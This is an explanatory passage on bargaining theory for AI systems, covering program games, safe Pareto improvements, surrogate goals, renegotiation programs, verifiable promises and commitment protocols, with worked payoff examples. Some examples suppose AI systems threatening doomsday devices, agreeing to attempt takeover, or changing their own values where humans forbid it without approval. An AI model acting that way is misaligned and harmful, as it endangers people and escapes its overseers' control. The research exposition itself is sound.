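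DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how players can fail to reach any equilibrium. Two AI assistants have to agree on one of three time slots for a meeting. Slot 1 gives the first assistant a payoff of 3 and the second 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If they choose different slots, they get nothing. Each assistant considers two programs. The stubborn program always chooses its own assistant's favorite slot. The flexible program does the same unless the other assistant's program is stubborn, in which case it chooses the other assistant's favorite.

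If *q* is the probability that the other player submits the flexible program, the stubborn program has an expected payoff of 3*q*. The flexible program has an expected payoff of 1 − *q*, because two flexible programs each pick their own player's favorite slot and the players don't meet. A player who puts *q* above 1/4 therefore submits the stubborn program. If both players do this, they don't meet, even though each program could read the other and each player chose sensibly given its beliefs. Reading the other program helps only if one's own program can respond to what it reads, and both players had a reason to submit a program that couldn't.

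The folk theorem also assumes that both players know all the payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) extends it to players with private information, who can commit to disclose what they know if the other side does something in return. This sometimes allows full cooperation when unconditional disclosure would not. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the more practical objection that all such schemes require agents to reveal their strategies or source code.

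### Making clashes less costly

If players can't be sure of avoiding a clash, they might agree to make it less harmful, as long as this doesn't encourage higher demands. In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to do this, the safe Pareto improvement, which leaves every player no worse off whatever their original strategies were and doesn't require them to agree on what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the general idea as making conflict less harmful while committing to bargain as if it were just as harmful as before.

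One kind of safe Pareto improvement is a surrogate goal. The target of a threat comes to care about something new, so that threateners will threaten that instead of what the target originally cared about. Suppose the Countess changes herself so that she would mind seeing the Baron burn 99 units of his own money exactly as much as being exposed. The Baron can now threaten to burn the money unless she pays. Suppose also she refuses 5 per cent of the time, whichever threat he makes.

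| Threat | Baron's expected payoff | Countess's, by her original goals |
|---|---|---|
| To reveal the affair | 4.5 | −14.5 |
| To burn 99 of his own money | 4.55 | −9.5 |

He prefers the new threat because it costs him slightly less to carry out. She prefers it because a burned banknote does her no harm by the standards she started with. The cost to him has to stay close to 100. At 99, he gains by threatening her if she refuses less than about 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 9.1 per cent at 100. If burning the money cost him only 10, he would gain whenever she refused less than half the time, so her present chance of refusing would deter him far less. She must also ignore people who burn money in front of her but know nothing about the affair, since they had no threat to replace.

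Simulated conflict applies the same idea to fights. In the earlier example of two states with equal chances of winning a territory worth 100, war was worth 30 to each. If they tossed a coin for the territory instead, each would expect 50. But a state that expected 50 from a breakdown would no longer accept an offer of 30, so breakdowns could become more common. The states therefore have to bargain as if a breakdown would lead to war, making the same demands and concessions, and toss the coin only if bargaining fails.

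Programs can make this arrangement explicit. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Each can submit a "renegotiation program" that makes the same demand as before, but proposes a substitute outcome if the demands clash and the other program is also a renegotiation program. Here, each proposes that both systems try to take over without using doomsday devices. If the proposals match, the systems carry out the substitute. They still fight, but they avoid the worst outcome without either lowering its demand.

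### Whether each player would take part

Sometimes nobody wants to adopt a change alone, even though everyone would benefit if everyone adopted it. DiGiovanni and colleagues asked when a player would choose a renegotiation program, given only its own beliefs about what the other side will submit. If the other program does not renegotiate, or proposes a different substitute, both programs act as they would have acted anyway. If the proposals match, the substitute is at least as good for both players. So a player never does worse by being willing to renegotiate, as long as the other side does not punish that willingness.

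The players still have to propose the same substitute. In the meeting example, the first player might propose slot 1 after every clash and the second might propose slot 2, which would bring back the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable substitutes, which can depend on the other program. A fixed rule then picks a result from the overlap between the two sets. The first player can accept slot 1 and any result that gives the second player no more than slot 1 does. The second player can do the same with slot 2. Both sets include slot 3, so the players meet then and get 1 each.

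Accepting slot 3 gives the second player only 1, the same payoff it would have got by giving in, so it does not reward stubbornness. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under their assumptions, players have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each of them at least their worst payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the result, describes the guarantee as no less than each player's least preferred trade. Players are not guaranteed more than this, because some beliefs would lead them to stop there.

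In the blackmail game, the efficient outcomes are the ones in which the Baron stays silent. Among these, the Baron's worst payoff is 0 and the Countess's worst is −10. After a clash, the Countess could destroy 10 units of her own money and the Baron could stay silent. She would lose the same 10 units as if she had paid him, and he would gain nothing, as if he had never threatened her, but both would avoid losing 100.

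The guarantee's value depends on the game. If two players are dividing 100 and either could demand all of it, the worst efficient payoff is 0. The guarantee then helps only when a conflict would be worse than getting nothing, as with a doomsday device.

The proof makes three assumptions that matter in threat games:

- **Simultaneous choice.** The players submit their programs independently. The Center on Long-Term Risk has unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need this, but has yet to check it precisely.
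- **No punishment.** Each player is certain that the other will not bargain harder against it because it is willing to renegotiate. An opponent might do so anyway if it relied on crude information, such as whether a program renegotiates at all.
- **Verifiable counterfactuals.** Each player can check how the other's program would have responded to a different program.

The blackmail game shows why the last two are needed. Suppose the Countess is known to refuse all threats, and offers to destroy 10 units after any clash. A Baron who threatens her now gets 10 if she unexpectedly pays and 0 if she refuses, so he loses nothing by trying. Without the offer, he would have left her alone. She should make the offer only to a Baron who would have threatened her anyway, so she has to know what his program would have done without the offer. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that one of the 2024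 algorithms makes its offer too freely, and expects such a condition to fix it.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Most people and organizations can't show one another their source code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) therefore studies safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can check by watching the players' actions. A court could enforce such a promise, or a player could keep it to protect their reputation.

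In the main example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. Each could also claim the whole seaway, but by default neither does, because claiming only the disputed part is always better for a country acting alone.

Before acting, the countries can agree to play a "token game". Each writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over at the same time. They promise in advance to carry out a particular lottery over real actions for each combination of words. The country that did better in the token game is listed first.

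| Papers | Payoffs without the token game | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One "navy", one "announce" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

If only one country writes "navy", for example, a lottery gives it a two-thirds chance of being the one whose navy takes the whole seaway. The country that takes it gets 8 and the other gets −1, so the lottery is worth 5 to the first country and 2 to the second. Every payoff in the last column is 0.6 times the old payoff plus 2. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, but its own formula gives −4, which the countries can reach by choosing with equal chances between two announcements and two navies.)

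Because all the payoffs change in the same proportion, the countries have no reason to play differently. With or without the token game, sending the navy is better if the other country's chance of doing so is below 3/13. By contrast, simply softening the clash raised the corresponding limit in the game with demands of 60. Sauerberg and Oesterheld still have to assume that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way.

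The method works only when outcomes other than the clash can also be improved. In a two-player game, no token game of this kind exists if at least two of the default outcomes have different payoffs and are already efficient. Those payoffs would have to stay the same, and a formula that multiplies by one constant and adds another can't leave two different numbers unchanged unless it leaves every number unchanged. This rules out the game with demands of 60, where every outcome except the clash is efficient, and the Baron and the Countess's game of commitments. The seaway dispute is not ruled out, because claiming the whole seaway creates gains that the countries would not reach by default.

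A stronger kind of promise does cover these games. If all the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can agree to replace only the bad outcomes, and a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever one of the default outcomes is inefficient. Sauerberg and Oesterheld accept that this condition is demanding, though a player might meet it by having publicly planned to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. They also consider promises not to use certain actions. These are easy to check, but deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement of this type is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games.

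### Commitments that players can take back

Some clashes happen only because news travels slowly, as when the Baron and the Countess each signed a commitment before hearing from the other. *Boomerang*, a protocol proposed in a forum post, would give such players time to withdraw. They make their commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each one arrives. Three rules apply:

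1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
2. Before then, its maker decides whether to withdraw it, and submits the decision in an encoded form that nobody else can read until the delay is over.
3. The decision may depend on what happens to another commitment, but only if the other one becomes binding first.

In the post's version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice commits to driving on, and Bob does the same one second later, before he has seen her commitment. Commitments take one minute to become binding, so each driver learns of the other's while they can still withdraw. Bob's becomes binding after Alice's, so he can't influence her decision, but he can make his own depend on it. He submits a decision to withdraw if she does not. She keeps her commitment, so he withdraws his and swerves,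 losing 20 instead of 100.

A fourth rule lets an earlier commitment depend on a later one if both sides allow it. Bob could then offer to declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if they both stop. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20.

One commenter objected that Alice would do better with a real commitment than with one that Bob could talk her out of. The commenter could not see what difference the protocol made if it did not change who committed first, and thought that if it did change the order, the first mover would commit irrevocably by some other means. The reply was that Alice keeps her advantage, because nobody can make her withdraw and her decision becomes final before Bob's. The protocol helps Bob, who committed only because he did not know he was second.

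This answers the objection for drivers who use the system, but players would still race to be first on the record. They would avoid a crash because the system gives them a shared answer about who was first, which two programs that read each other's code may not have. The post describes outside commitments as the main obstacle. The protocol works only if committing elsewhere is harder or less convincing, and establishing such a system would probably take a great deal of cooperation. A player could also get around the secrecy rule by announcing a decision early and paying a trusted third party to submit it.

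### Committing in stages

Program games usually begin with each player submitting a complete program. Kalai and colleagues noted in 2010 that a fuller theory should allow players to commit gradually and allow for commitments that others can only partly observe. DiGiovanni set out a model of this kind in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 21, 2026).

The model divides an interaction between two AI systems into two phases. The second begins once each system knows which program the other has committed to. The programs then make demands, and either agree or fall back on their outside options, which may include conflict. One simple program demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept this. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Two copies of this program would share equally, because neither would accept getting nothing.

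Most of the strategy takes place in the first phase, when an agent can do three things. It can make a partial commitment, which rules out some of the programs it could later use but doesn't yet choose one. For example, it might hand its future bargaining to a successor that follows a particular decision theory. It can open or close a channel through which it learns about the other side's commitments. It can also prepare by thinking further or developing better ways to commit.

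An agent may close a channel to protect a plan that it can't yet commit to. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but needs more time to make it credible. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand, but this would benefit him only if she learned of it and adjusted. By visibly cutting herself off from such news, she shows him that he would gain nothing from the demand. The Countess could do the same by publicly refusing to open her letters until her own commitment was ready. But Bob may also close his channel, and then neither can find out that their commitments are incompatible.

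DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, have accurate beliefs about each other, eventually share a decision theory, or commit at the same time. The model can therefore describe the failed meeting, where both players acted sensibly on mistaken beliefs. The tradeoff is that it does not predict who will win. It also leaves out private information, commitments that are only partly credible, and reputations among more than two agents.

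### What has to come first

Safe Pareto improvements do not require the players to agree on whose demand comes first, but the order in which each player makes her own commitments still matters. The Countess's surrogate goal worked because she refused 5 per cent of the time whichever threat she faced. Suppose she chooses her refusal policy after deciding to adopt the goal, but while she still has her original values. By those values, burning money does her no harm, so she would rather refuse every time the Baron threatens it. A Baron who foresaw this would go back to threatening exposure. If she adopts the goal first, she will mind the burning as much as exposure when she chooses the policy, so she will have the same reasons to pay as before.

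The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. But in a commitment race, the time an agent spends adopting surrogate goals gives its opponent time to lock in a demand.

Renegotiation has a related problem. Suppose two players who can each lock in a demand for 60 agree that a clash will give them 40 each instead of nothing. The 2024 theorem would allow this, since 40 is the lowest payoff either player gets in any efficient outcome of that game. Locking in is now never worse than staying flexible, and it is better against a flexible opponent, so both lock in and get 40. Without the agreement, each would have got 48 on average in the symmetric equilibrium. The agreement improves every clash, but it leaves the players worse off because they choose their demands knowing about it.

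The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two conditions that might prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand it would have made if the other side had not taken part. Players who choose simultaneously, including the two who locked in, meet this condition automatically. Under foreknowledge independence, an agent makes the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. The players who locked in may violate this condition, since they might have stayed flexible without the agreement. Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary. If it is, agents have stronger reason to adopt surrogate goals before they decide what to demand.

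Early decisions could also remove the option. For good safety reasons, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human could be reached. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current AI models endorse irreversible commitments without considering alternatives such as surrogate goals, first in simple conversations and then in negotiations between AI agents.
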